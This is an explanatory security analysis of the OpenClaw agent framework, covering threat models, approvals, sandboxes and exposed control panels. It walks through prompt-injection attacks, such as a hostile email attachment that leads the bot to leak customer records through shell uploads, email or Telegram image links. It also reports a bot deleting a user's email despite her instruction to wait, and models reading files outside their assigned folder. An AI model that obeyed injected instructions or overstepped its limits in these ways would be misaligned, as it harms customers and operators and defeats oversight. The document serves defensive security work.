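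Because of the last limit, running commands on the host and running them in a sandbox each have a drawback. On the host, commands can use the proxy but may also be able to open the database that contains the secrets. A sandbox can keep commands away from that database, but the operator then needs another way to give them access to GitHub.

### A booking platform with one developer

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses a realistic but invented case to show which kinds of access matter most. A developer runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw on a personal workstation. The developer instructs the bot over Telegram, and the bot also reads and answers customers' support emails. The bot runs commands without a sandbox. Its workspace contains the source code, deployment scripts and a `.env` file with the password to the production database, which the website, payment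 system and reports all use.

The researchers identified seven assets and nine ways in which they could come to harm:

| Asset | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| API credentials | Someone steals the keys |
| Messaging accounts | The bot sends unauthorised messages to customers or contacts |
| Workspace files | Source code or secrets leak |
| Conversation history and memory | Someone poisons the long-term memory |
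| The bot itself | A configuration change weakens its security |
| Production database | Someone steals customer records; heavy queries stop the platform; bookings or invoices become wrong |
| The platform's customers | The bot sends them phishing messages |

They rated the impact of poisoned memory as moderate and the other eight as high.

To estimate likelihood, they used attack trees. An attack tree divides a harmful outcome into objectives and lists the possible routes to each one. An attacker needs only one route per objective, so an objective is as likely as its easiest route. But the attacker has to achieve every objective, so the whole attack is only as likely as the hardest one:

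L = min over objectives (max over routes of the route's likelihood)

If low, moderate and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the paper's risk scores equal L multiplied by impact, which gives a scale from 1 to 9.

In the main example, a malicious customer emails an attachment that contains hidden instructions. The attacker wants to make the bot follow the instructions and to get other customers' records out. The bot can upload the records with a shell command, email them, or put them in the address of an image in its Telegram reply. Telegram fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. Both objectives are highly likely to succeed, so the risk score is 3 × 3 = 9.

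Running commands in a container without network access blocks the upload, but the score remains 9 because the messaging tool runs on the gateway, outside the container, and can still send the email and the Telegram image. The score falls to 3 only if the operator also restricts whom the bot may email and removes data-carrying links from its replies. These measures don't make the bot less likely to follow the injected instructions, because it still has to read customers' email.

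| Outcome | Cause | Default score | Controls | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | Container without network access | 9 |
| Stolen customer records | Malicious customer | 9 | The container, an email recipient list and link filtering | 3 |
| Platform stops working | Competitor | 9 | Limits on query time, query cost and connections | 3 |
| Wrong booking records | The model's own mistake | 6 | Read-only database account | 3 |

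The competitor in the third row puts an instruction on a web page that the developer asks the bot to research. The bot then runs a query that pairs every booking with every other booking. With 100,000 bookings, that would be 10 billion pairs, enough to tie up the database for the website and payment system too.

The last row involves no attacker. The developer asks the bot to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the model writes a query that leaves out the "unpaid" condition. The bot cancels the paid bookings too, customers receive cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to issue refunds. A container doesn't help in either database case, because the bot needs the database to do its work.

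The researchers assigned these scores by judgement, without attacking a running bot or measuring how well the controls worked. The score for the accident is also debatable, because they rate accidental damage to the database as moderate but score this outcome with the high impact they assign to deliberate damage. With a moderate impact, the default score would be 4 instead of 6.

The read-only account would also prevent the bot from cancelling any bookings, even those the developer wanted cancelled, and the score doesn't reflect this drawback. As another option, Van hamme and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each change before the database makes it permanent. That would suit a developer who sometimes needs the bot to edit records.

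The container result shows why the score alone can mislead. The score depends on the easiest remaining route, so it doesn't change when an operator closes one of several equally easy routes. The researchers recommend also counting the open routes. For the hypothetical team, a container would be worth having even if the bot could still leak data through Slack.

### Stolen configuration files

Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers (malware that collects passwords and files), reported a theft of OpenClaw data in February 2026. The malware had infected a user's computer and copied the bot's files along with others. It searched for sensitive file types and for folders with certain names, including `.openclaw`, but had no feature specific to OpenClaw.

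The thief obtained three kinds of data:

- `openclaw.json`, with the user's email address, the location of the workspace and the gateway's token.
- `device.json`, with the private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw.
- `soul.md` and memory files, including `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md`.

A thief with the token can control the bot from elsewhere only if the gateway's port is exposed, according to The Hacker News (2026). Hudson Rock says that the private key could let an attacker pass as the victim's device, and that the memory files probably contained private messages and calendar entries. These statements describe what a thief could do with the files, not what happened after the theft.

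This infection came from an ordinary infostealer on the computer, not from a chat message or a prompt injection. The bot's folder held more files for it to steal. Even a team that restricts its chat channels perfectly can lose the same files if someone installs malware on the bot's machine.

OpenClaw's May 2026 instructions tell operators to replace the gateway token, remote client passwords, chat tokens and model keys after a suspected leak. They don't mention the device's private key, so an operator should also remove the device's pairing and create a new one. These steps don't protect the private information in the memory files, which the thief already has.

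Attackers have also used skills to look for credentials. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes the ClawHavoc campaign, which researchers first linked to 341 malicious skills on ClawHub and later to more than 800, roughly 20% of the registry. The skills mainly targeted the plain-text `.env` file in the folder OpenClaw used when it was called Clawdbot.

Current versions of OpenClaw store API keys in several locations, not all in one plain-text file as claimed by Auth0, which sells identity and access services. Auth0's counts of bad skills, like the others, don't show how many operators were affected.

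## Approvals and sandboxes between the model and the shell

A bot's access does less harm if something stops an unwanted command or limits what it can touch. Operators tend to merge three measures that work very differently:

| Measure | Example | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Ask me before you delete anything" | Nothing, though the model usually complies |
| Approval | The gateway holds a command until a person accepts it | Software outside the model |
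| Isolation | The command runs in a container without the password file | The operating system |

### Telling a bot to wait

In early 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how her OpenClaw bot deleted her email even though she had told it to wait for her confirmation. Nobody had attacked the bot. Her instruction was text in the model's context, and no program checked the bot's tool calls against it.

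In May 2026, OpenClaw described rules in the system prompt as "soft guidance only" and said that hard enforcement comes from tool policy, approvals, sandboxing and channel allowlists.

Instructions can still help, as they did for Fiu in the public email challenge. But instructions that usually work are a poor safeguard against irreversible actions, such as emptying a mailbox, because one failure is enough to do the damage.

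With an enforced approval, the gateway would have held the deletion until Yue accepted it, however the model interpreted her instruction. But OpenClaw's command approvals apply to shell commands on a real machine, so if a bot deletes messages through a dedicated email tool, the operator needs a separate check for that tool.

### What OpenClaw does by default

By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the gateway's machine without asking for approval, and its sandbox is off. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes this as a setup for one trusted operator and leaves companies to configure something stricter. The defaults were the same in May 2026. The maintainers call the lack of prompts an intentional user-experience choice, not a vulnerability.

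OpenClaw also advertises "conservative defaults", but its examples are the loopback address, pairing and group allowlists. These limit who can reach the bot but not which commands it can run.

An operator can choose among five modes for commands on the host, which OpenClaw's *Permission modes* describes:

| Mode | What happens to a command |
|---|---|
| `deny` | The gateway refuses it |
| `allowlist` | It runs if it is on the allowlist; otherwise the gateway refuses it |
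| `ask` | It runs if it is on the allowlist; otherwise a person decides |
| `auto` | It runs if it is on the allowlist; otherwise an automatic reviewer usually decides |
| `full` (default) | It runs without an ordinary prompt |

OpenClaw recommends `auto` mode for coding agents that need access to the host. The reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it with a reason, or ask a person. After three refusals in a row on the gateway's machine, a person has to decide. This saves the team many prompts, but it replaces a fixed rule with the reviewer's judgement of risk.

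OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* describes three sandbox settings: `off` runs everything on the host, `all` puts every session in the sandbox, and `non-main` sandboxes every session except the main one. With `non-main`, a command requested in a Slack channel may run in a container while the same command from the main session runs on the host.

If the sandbox is off and the operator lets OpenClaw choose where to run commands, they run on the gateway's machine. If the operator has explicitly required a sandbox but hasn't set one up, commands fail. The explicit setting is safer because the operator learns from a failed job that the sandbox is missing.

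An operator can set approval rules both in OpenClaw's configuration and on the machine that runs the command. The stricter rule normally applies, but a session with full permission on the gateway's machine can skip the machine's own rules. OpenClaw has a command that prints the resulting policy, and checking that output is more reliable than reading either set of rules alone.

Two checks have changed since May 2026, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. The model's configuration tool can no longer write settings, and the bot requests most lasting changes through a separate tool. A session with full access makes permitted changes without a prompt, while a restricted session needs a person's approval. OpenClaw also no longer blocks plugins based on its own scan for dangerous code. An operator who wants such a check can supply a program that allows, warns about or blocks each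 installation.

### Approvals in other agents

OpenClaw's *Policy as code* acknowledges that Claude Code, Codex and Goose also enforce approvals in code. Codex's command-line tool and Goose are open source. When OpenClaw runs Codex in `auto` mode, it typically has Codex send approval requests to an automatic reviewer and limit file changes to the workspace. By default, OpenClaw applies neither restriction to commands it runs itself.

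Hermes Agent can run shell, file and Python work in a separate environment while its main process stays outside it. According to OpenClaw, what that work can reach in either product still depends on the enabled tools, shared folders and network rules.

Docker's *Permissions* describes a different system for the company's own agent software, in which deny rules override allow rules. The session's safety mode determines what happens to any tool call that neither covers. An operator who switches agents therefore has to check again whether an unlisted command runs, waits for approval or fails, and on which machine it runs.

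### What an approval can verify

Suppose the bot tries to run a script called `check_login.py` to find out why the login test fails. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the software ties an approval to one command. It records the arguments, the working folder and the program that will run the script, and it tries to record the script's contents too. It checks the program and the script again before starting the command. If someone has changed the script since the approval, or put another program where the system would find it first, the command doesn't run. OpenClaw also refuses the command if it can't identify exactly one local script to check.

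These checks help ensure that the command that runs is the one the engineer approved, but they can't establish that the command is harmless. `check_login.py` may load other files, and the content check doesn't cover all of them. OpenClaw calls this protection best-effort and recommends sandboxing and separate hosts for strong boundaries.

Even a familiar command can be dangerous. `npm test` runs whatever a JavaScript project defines as its tests, so if an attacker has changed that definition, the engineer still sees the same two words. To notice the change, she would have to read the code that the command runs.

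Command allowlists have the same weakness. An operator who allows `python3` without restricting its arguments has allowed nearly anything a Python program can do. OpenClaw can require review or approval when a command contains code typed directly on the command line, but this setting is off by default and the gateway recognises only certain forms of such code.

Checking commands against the allowlist can also fail. GitLab lists a flaw in how OpenClaw tried to limit a few programs to text from another command. The gateway checked their arguments before the shell expanded them, for example by replacing a wildcard with file names, so a program could receive different arguments from the ones the gateway had checked.

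The approval step doesn't check whether the person approving a command has the right to do what the command does. A junior engineer who can answer approval prompts can approve a command that reads a repository she has no right to open. OpenClaw describes approvals as a way to reduce accidental execution, not as a boundary between users.

The model must not be able to answer its own approval prompts. OpenClaw's Mac app keeps approval panels out of its screen-control tool's screenshots and blocks that tool's mouse and keyboard input while a prompt is waiting. These protections don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation tools on the same Mac. OpenClaw therefore advises against combining approvals with unrestricted computer control for a model the operator doesn't trust.

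### What prompts ask of a busy team

One message about the login test led to three commands. If each of the ten engineers sends five such requests a day and every command needs approval, the team gets 150 approval prompts a day. Answering them at 20 seconds each takes 50 minutes, and 20 seconds is rarely enough to find out why the bot chose a command.

The approver needs to know where the details of a command came from. OpenClaw's Mac panel shows the command, its working folder, the agent and the machine. If the command sends a database backup to an outside address, the panel doesn't show whether that address came from a colleague or from a customer's ticket. An engineer who knows the team's backup system might notice a suspicious address, but another who happens to be in the channel may see only that somebody asked for a backup and the bot is making one.

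Mistakes can be just as hard to catch when no attacker is involved. In *MATRA*'s booking example, an approver would have had to notice the missing "unpaid" condition in a query that otherwise did what the developer wanted. The error would have been much easier to see if the approval prompt had also shown the number of bookings affected.

OpenClaw can attach a plain summary to some approvals, such as how many people will receive an email or the amount of a payment. The component requesting approval must supply these facts, because OpenClaw doesn't work them out from the command. For an ordinary shell command, the approver may have only the command to judge by.

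Operators can forward approval prompts to Slack, Discord or Telegram. An ordinary job waits for the answer, and if nobody responds in time, OpenClaw refuses the command by default. This is safe, but a job that starts at night can fail because everybody is asleep. An operator who changes the fallback to `full` to avoid such failures may let a command run without anyone's approval.

The "Always allow here" button reduces repeated prompts by approving the same command with the same arguments in the same folder. This works well for a fixed command such as a test run, but the code that the command starts can still change. Similar approvals from before version 2026.8.1 applied in any folder, and OpenClaw disables them after an upgrade.

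For scheduled jobs on the gateway's machine, OpenClaw sends approval prompts to the control panel and other connected approval apps, never to chat, where they would repeat at every run. If none of these is connected, OpenClaw refuses the command immediately. A lasting approval applies only to one job and one exact command, and it ends if someone substantially changes the job.

A team will probably make better decisions if approval prompts appear only for actions with serious consequences, such as deleting data or releasing code. Someone who has accepted 40 harmless directory listings in a row is likely to accept the next command too.

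### An approval layer against 47 attacks

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, measured how much an added approval layer helped OpenClaw. They wrote 47 scenarios in six categories:

- disguised commands
- attempts to leave the workspace
- indirect prompt injection
- abuse of trusted software and its settings
- resource exhaustion and false memories
- attempts to gain extra rights or do more than the task required

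The scenarios ran with six language models, once without the added layer and once with it, for up to three conversational turns each time.

The layer examined each tool call before it ran. An allowlist let through commands considered safe, such as `git status` and `npm test`. Three more checks looked for suspicious intent, patterns matching known attack techniques, and risky operations outside the sandbox. The layer then rated the call's risk. Under the strict policy used in the test, a person had to approve anything rated medium or above, and a request that nobody answered in time was supposed to fail.

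Without the layer, the models blocked between 17.0% and 83.0% of the scenarios. With it, the range was 19.1% to 91.5%. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Blocked without the layer | Extra blocks from the layer | Not blocked by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3 Max | 32 | 2 | 13 |
| GPT 5.3 Codex | 23 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 13 | 2 | 32 |
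| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 1 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 1 | 38 |

Claude accounts for most of the 91.5%. It blocked 39 scenarios by itself, and the layer blocked four more. Across all six models, the layer stopped 18 of the 156 attacks that the models had let through, or about 12%.

The layer caught half of the attacks that Claude missed but only one of the 39 that DeepSeek missed, although the weakest models should have benefited most because they left it the most attacks to catch. Shan and colleagues suggest that models with moderate protection benefit most from such a layer, but that doesn't explain why the same rules missed so many commands from DeepSeek. Gaps in the rules are part of the reason. The layer examined each call separately, so an attack split into several harmless-looking steps could pass. DeepSeek also ran all three encoded attacks with the layer on. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek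 all followed an injected instruction to send environment variables to an outside server, although the layer had patterns for this kind of theft.

The study's headline numbers provide limited evidence about human approval. Shan and colleagues left tests with human operators approving commands to future work, so the results don't show how often a busy engineer would accept a harmful command. The results also don't include the number of legitimate commands that would have triggered a prompt, which a team would need to estimate the workload. The paper gives the number of patterns as both 35 and more than 55, which makes the layer harder to judge or reproduce.

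The choice of scenarios affects the percentages too. Some were mild, such as showing the operating system's version or listing running services, which a coding bot may have good reasons to do. Only one of the 47 scenarios tested indirect injection, the main danger for a bot that reads customers' tickets.

The most quoted result is that the models blocked only 17% of "sandbox escapes" on average across three scenarios, in which the sandbox was a designated folder. In the runs without the layer, the test setup logged commands that left the folder but didn't block them. The result shows that models readily read files outside their assigned folder, but not that commands can break out of containers, which Shan and colleagues recommend as a remedy, along with virtual machines.

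### What a container keeps apart

A container gives a command its own view of files, running programs and the network. OpenClaw's standard container has no network connection and read-only system files, and it runs commands as an ordinary user without special system privileges. By default, commands also work in a separate folder and can't see the bot's real workspace.

In this container, an injected command can't read the hypothetical company's Slack tokens or staging password from the virtual machine, even if the model fully cooperates with the attacker. But the bot can't diagnose the login test there either, because it has no repository, no password and no connection to the staging database. The operator has to pass these in, and each addition gives an unwanted command something to work with:

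| What the operator passes in | What an unwanted command can do with it |
|---|---|
| The repository folder, read-only | Read the code and any passwords stored beside it |
| The repository folder, writable | Also change code that people later run outside the container |
| The staging password and a connection to the database | Read the data, and change it if the account permits |
| The GitHub token and a connection to GitHub | Copy all 30 repositories |
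| Open internet access | Send anything it can read to an outside server |

Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code users that any isolation method with outgoing network access can leak data the agent can read, and that any method with a writable project folder lets the agent change the code in it.

If the operator passes a password into the sandbox and later opens the network so that the bot can install packages, a command that could previously only read the password can now send it anywhere.

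OpenClaw doesn't allow certain host folders to be mounted in the container, including `/etc` and the folders that usually hold SSH keys and Amazon cloud credentials. It also blocks Docker's control socket, through which a command could start another container with access to the host's files. Operators can't turn off this blocklist, and OpenClaw checks where symbolic links lead, so a link with a harmless name doesn't get around it. But the list covers only well-known locations, so it doesn't protect a password in an ordinary project folder.

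If a container has write access to the bot's workspace, a command running in it could add an instruction to `AGENTS.md` and so influence later jobs without touching the rest of the host. Read-only access prevents this, but it also disables the bot's file-editing tools, so the bot could examine the login test but not fix it there.

Products also differ in what they sandbox, so an operator should check which of an agent's tools the sandbox covers. OpenClaw runs shell commands and file tools in the sandbox, while the gateway and its tokens stay outside. Claude Code's sandboxed shell tool restricts shell commands, but the built-in file tools still run directly on the host. Anthropic offers other setups that run the whole program inside a sandbox.

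OpenClaw also has a deliberate way out of the sandbox, an "elevated" setting that lets permitted senders run commands on the host. The approval rules apply again there, but under their permissive defaults, a sender with elevated access can bypass the container without anyone else's approval.

OpenClaw describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". In May 2026, security researchers disclosed flaws in it that the maintainers had fixed in version 2026.4.22. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a serious kernel flaw can let a command escape even a correctly configured container. On the hypothetical virtual machine, that command could then reach the gateway's Slack tokens, because the gateway runs on the same machine.

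## How the control panel becomes reachable from the internet

The sender checks, approvals and sandbox all depend on settings that the operator controls. Someone who gets into the control panel can change those settings without an account on any chat service.

### What the panel gives a visitor

OpenClaw's gateway serves its web pages, WebSocket and HTTP interface on one port, 18789 by default. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* describes the shared token or password for the HTTP interface as "effectively all-or-nothing operator access". A program with this credential can read conversations, start jobs, answer approval prompts and administer the gateway, even if it asks for narrower rights.

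In the hypothetical company, the bot takes Slack orders from ten engineers and refuses the other 35 channel members. This restriction doesn't apply to the control panel, where anyone who connects with the right token counts as the operator. A stranger with that token could give the bot orders directly, add an account to the Slack allowlist or turn off the sandbox.

The gateway also accounts for many of OpenClaw's known flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and assigns 121 to the gateway's WebSocket interface, slightly more than to the code that receives chat messages (119). Seven of the 121 were critical and 47 were high severity. These numbers partly reflect where people looked, since a coordinated audit produced 73 advisories in the first two and a half weeks. But the gateway connects all the other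 parts, so a serious flaw there can affect them all.

### How an operator puts the panel online

Cruz reconstructs how people end up exposing a panel that was private when they installed it. OpenClaw's setup asks where the gateway should listen. The main choices were loopback, "LAN" and Tailscale, a service that builds a private network between approved devices. Despite its name, "LAN" makes the gateway listen on every network interface the machine has, not just the one on the office network. A home computer usually has a router between it and the internet, but a rented server often has its own public address, so choosing "LAN" there can expose the panel to everyone.

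An operator who rents a server and wants to reach the bot from anywhere is likely to choose "LAN". In early 2026, the panel would then load but not connect. According to the error message, the browser had blocked the device identity, a key OpenClaw uses to recognise a paired browser, because the page had arrived over unencrypted HTTP. The recommended fixes were to use HTTPS through Tailscale or open the panel on the gateway's own machine. For people who had to stay on HTTP, the message also included a setting to change, `allowInsecureAuth`.

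Cruz found two common ways around the error. Some operators changed the setting, a one-line edit that removed device identity and pairing from the panel and left only the token or password. Others installed a reverse proxy, a program such as nginx that accepts requests from the internet and passes them to the gateway's loopback address. The proxy took more work and could leave the panel with no authentication.

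Operators who changed the setting still had to choose a token or password, but OpenClaw had no rules about its strength. In Cruz's test, OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a". Users could also put the token in the panel's web address, which might leave it in the browser's history.

OpenClaw's control panel no longer needs the HTTP workaround because it now creates the device key itself, so pairing also works on an unencrypted page. Anyone on the network path can still read that page and the shared token. An older switch that disabled the device check no longer does anything. The gateway will not start with a blank token, the word "null" or a placeholder copied from published examples. The security audit only warns about tokens under 24 characters, so an operator who does not run it can presumably still use a one-character token.

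### Why visitors through a proxy looked local

Early versions gave extra trust to connections from the gateway's own machine. When nginx runs on that machine and forwards a request, the gateway receives the connection from a loopback address, so early versions could treat a remote stranger's request as if it came from the local operator.

According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly showed in January 2026 that attackers could get into a bot through its internet-facing processes and then use whatever its owner had connected, including Signal messages. He listed "proxy trust issues" among the flaws. MITRE describes an investigation dated 25 January in which a researcher found hundreds of exposed control interfaces, obtained credentials for connected applications from the configuration file, and gave the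 bot orders through the panel's chat. The researcher gained root access inside the container.

O'Reilly, who contributed fixes himself, said Steinberger responded quickly. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option of running the gateway without authentication. A mode without authentication appears again in the current documentation, but the gateway won't start on a non-loopback address unless the operator has configured authentication.

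The gateway now also checks for proxies, which normally add a header with the visitor's real address to each request. It no longer treats a request with this header as local, even when the request arrives over loopback. The gateway trusts the header only if the operator has listed the proxy's address under `trustedProxies`. If a proxy on the same machine isn't listed, the gateway rejects its requests to the panel and reports what the operator needs to configure.

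This fix works only if the headers are accurate. A visitor can write a false address into the header before the request reaches the proxy, and a proxy that appends the real address will pass the false one along too. OpenClaw therefore tells operators to make the proxy overwrite the header. Requests through a proxy that adds no header presumably still look local. Those visitors would need the token, but they might skip the pairing step, because the gateway automatically approves new devices that connect directly over loopback.

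Censys notes that many operators reportedly used Cloudflare Tunnels to reach their bots without opening a port. When the tunnel program runs on the same machine as the gateway, visitors' connections appear to the gateway to come from a local address. Anyone who knows the tunnel's public hostname may be able to reach the panel unless the operator adds a login in front of it.

These problems are not unique to AI. O'Reilly pointed out that misconfigured authentication and exposed administration pages have existed as long as the web. Any bot that gives local connections special rights can be exposed in the same way when someone puts a proxy in front of it.

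### Which address OpenClaw uses by default

Published accounts disagree about whether operators have to do anything to expose the panel. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) reports that OpenClaw listened on every network interface by default. Techzine makes the same claim, and both articles are based on research by SecurityScorecard, a security-ratings company. Censys, writing at about the same time, described the default as local.

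The answer depends on how the operator installed the program:

| Installation | Earlier default | Current default |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on an ordinary machine | Loopback | Loopback |
| In a container | Loopback | Every interface inside the container |

The container default changed because loopback didn't work there. A container has its own loopback address, separate from the host's. *docs(gateway): document Docker bridge networking and loopback bind caveat (#28001)*, a documentation change, explains that traffic forwarded by Docker arrives on the container's ordinary network interface, so a gateway listening only on loopback never receives it. The documented workarounds were to choose "LAN" or let the container share the host's network. The current version detects that it is in a container and listens on every interface unless the operator has chosen something else.

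SecurityScorecard's claim therefore doesn't fit an ordinary installation, then or now. It may describe the gateways the company found in its scans, which all had reachable addresses because the scanner couldn't find any others.

Listening on every interface in a container doesn't by itself put the control panel on the internet. OpenClaw's standalone image doesn't publish a port on the host, so someone has to do that separately. Even without a published port, other containers on the same Docker network can reach the gateway, and so can any machine with a network route to the container.

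Even if the panel is exposed only to the office network, more people than the ten engineers can reach it. OpenClaw can also announce itself to nearby devices through Bonjour, Apple's system for finding printers and similar equipment. This starts automatically on Macs. The default announcement includes the gateway's port but not the installation path, which can contain a username.

### How a Docker port gets past the firewall

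*ASTELD* (2026), a proposed classification system for AI agents, lists Docker misconfiguration among the main reasons that OpenClaw gateways are reachable from the public internet. One form of misconfiguration can expose a gateway even when the operator has set up a firewall.

Many Linux servers use UFW, a tool that simplifies managing the system's firewall rules. Blocking incoming connections with UFW normally blocks traffic addressed to programs on the host. When Docker publishes a container's port, however, the host forwards the traffic to the container, and Docker adds its own firewall rules to accept it. UFW can therefore list port 18789 as blocked while the panel remains open to anyone who connects.

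OpenClaw recommends putting the restrictions in the DOCKER-USER rule set, which the system checks before Docker's own rules. IPv6 has separate rules, so a server can be closed on its IPv4 address and open on its IPv6 address. Rules that name a network interface can also fail without an error, because hosting companies give interfaces different names. OpenClaw therefore recommends scanning the server's public address afterwards to see which ports are open. A cloud provider's firewall in front of the virtual machine avoids the problem, because it drops the traffic before Docker's rules apply.

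Other self-hosted software has the same split between ordinary and container installations. *Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own machine and makes them available to other programs. Its ordinary installation listens on loopback, but its official Docker image listens on every interface, and the standard command for starting it publishes the port. Ollama has no built-in authentication, so its users are worse protected than OpenClaw's in that respect. However, an exposed Ollama server gives strangers computing power and control of the models, but no built-in way to run shell commands.

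### Web pages that reached a loopback gateway

Loopback keeps other machines out, but any program on the same machine can connect. That includes the browser, which runs code from every website the operator visits. In early 2026, researchers found two ways for a web page to take over a gateway that listened only on loopback.

GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026) describes the first flaw, CVE-2026-25253. The control panel accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, immediately connected to that address and sent its stored token. An attacker could steal the token by getting the operator to open a link that named the attacker's server. The attacker could then reach the local gateway through the operator's browser and use the token to change the sandbox and tool settings and run commands on the host.

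The attack worked only if the operator had signed in to the panel in that browser and then opened a hostile link or page. The flaw scores 8.8 on the ten-point severity scale and affected every version before 2026.1.29. Since that release, users have had to confirm a new gateway address before the panel connects to it.

According to the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026), researchers at DepthFirst found the flaw, and the fix came out shortly before the public disclosure in early February. The university told users to replace their tokens if they had visited untrusted sites while running an affected version. Installing the update doesn't help if an attacker has already copied the token.

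The second attack let any website the user visited take over OpenClaw, without a special link. Oasis Security's *Vulnerability chain in OpenClaw allows any website to silently take full control* (2026) attributes this to a combination of design decisions that each looked reasonable. Browsers let any page open a WebSocket to the user's own machine. OpenClaw limited failed logins from other machines but not from the same machine (loopback), so a page could try hundreds of passwords a second. Once the page found the right one, the gateway automatically approved it as a trusted device because the connection was local.

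The title refers to "any website", but the website still had to guess the password. The table assumes 300 guesses a second:

| Password or token | Possibilities | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| One lower-case letter | 26 | Less than a tenth of a second |
| An entry on a list of common passwords | 100,000 | 5.6 minutes |
| Six random lower-case letters | About 309 million | 12 days |
| 32 random bytes | About 10⁷⁷ | About 10⁶⁷ years |

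The page also had to stay open while it guessed the password. An operator with a common password could have lost control of the bot while reading an article, but a long random token would have stopped the attack. OpenClaw's setup now generates a token by default.

The maintainers rated the flaw high severity and fixed it within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The gateway now limits failed logins from web pages even over loopback, and counts them separately for each website. It slows repeated failures from other local programs but never locks those programs out, so an attacker can't block the operator's own command-line tool. It still approves new devices automatically when they connect directly over loopback with the right credentials, so a malicious program on the operator's machine may need only the token to be approved.

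Moving the bot to a virtual machine doesn't fully separate it from an engineer's browser. OpenClaw's *Exposure runbook* includes an SSH tunnel among its access methods, and this tunnel makes the gateway's loopback port available on the engineer's laptop. While the tunnel was open, a web page on the laptop could have tried to guess the password in the same way, and the gateway would have treated the connection as local.

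The browser behaves the same way with any coding agent that starts a local web server for its interface, not only OpenClaw. Such an agent needs to check which website is connecting and require a secret that can't be guessed, even if the server listens only on loopback. An agent that runs in a terminal and opens no port doesn't have this weakness.

### How many panels are exposed

Published counts of exposed instances range from almost 1,000 to more than 600,000. Cruz and Censys ran their own searches in January and February. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's result from February. CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) gives a later SecurityScorecard figure and the result of a new search of Censys's data. The largest counts come from a public watchboard of exposed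 gateways. AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* and fanweixiao's *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard* give different totals for it.

| Date in 2026 | Reported by | Method | What the number counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–27 January | Cruz | Bitsight's general internet scan | Distinct instances over the whole period | Almost 1,000 |
| 27 January–8 February | Cruz | Daily probe of port 18789 | Distinct instances over the whole period | More than 30,000 |
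| 31 January | Censys | Search for two page titles | Panels visible at that date | 21,639 |
| Early February | Infosecurity Magazine | SecurityScorecard's internet scan | Instances, on 28,663 addresses | 40,214 |
| February | CyberDesserts | SecurityScorecard's software fingerprints | Exposed instances at the reported peak | 135,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys's software fingerprints on four ports | Instances that responded to recent probes | 63,070 |
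| Late March | *ASTELD* | Unspecified "live checks" | Instances described as internet-facing | About 500,000 or more |
| Undated | AI Insight Log | Watchboard | Listed instances | 250,586 |
| Undated | fanweixiao | Watchboard | Listed instances | 605,904 |

Bitsight's 30,000 is a cumulative count, which can be much larger than the number online at any one time. Xu and colleagues scanned for Ollama every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses, but only 16,059 were online on the last day. More than a quarter of the 152,137 addresses appeared on just one day.

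SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 instances at 28,663 addresses, or about 1.4 instances per address. Neither figure is the number of operators, because one person can appear several times.

A search can miss whole groups of exposed control panels, depending on its method. In January, Censys searched for pages titled "Moltbot Control" or "clawdbot Control". The project had changed its name to OpenClaw the day before, so the search would have missed panels with the new title. The March search covered ports 18789, 18791, 18792 and 18793, and all but 65 of the results were on 18789. It would have missed a panel behind a reverse proxy on the usual web port. CyberDesserts says that Shodan, another search engine for internet-connected machines, finds only a fraction as many when the search relies on programs identifying themselves by name. It estimates that counts from two methods can differ by a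 factor of 1,000 on the same day.

These differences make the trend hard to determine. CyberDesserts compares SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 exposed instances with the 63,070 in Censys's data and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks. Some operators probably closed their ports after the February warnings, but the two figures come from different companies using different scanners. SecurityScorecard's count had more than tripled within weeks of its first report. If that total included instances that had already gone offline, the comparison overstates the drop.

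The half million in *ASTELD* is about eight times the Censys count of 63,070 from the same period, plausibly because the larger figure accumulated over time and includes instances that had gone offline. The watchboard records whether each instance is active, which suggests that it also lists inactive ones. It also advertises a commercial service for running agents safely, so its owner benefits from a large number. Until someone publishes a method that others can check, the Censys count is the better estimate of how many gateways were online at the end of March.

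The meaning of a number can also change as people repeat it. *ASTELD* reports more than 30,000 instances with "material security risks" in late March. Claw Times, summarizing a VentureBeat article, attributes a nearly identical figure to Bitsight. The figure is probably Cruz's count from January and February, which included every panel his probe could find, however well protected.

### Reachable, open and vulnerable

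Most of the 21,639 panels that Censys found on the public internet still required a token before a visitor could see or control anything. Some were weakly protected, given that OpenClaw accepted one-letter passwords, but the count doesn't measure how many gateways a stranger could have controlled.

SecurityScorecard flagged 12,812 instances as open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run commands on them. The coverage also reports that 63% of deployments were vulnerable or exploitable. These two figures don't describe the same group, since 12,812 is about 32% of the 40,214 instances and 45% of the 28,663 addresses. The 63% may include less serious problems or use a different total.

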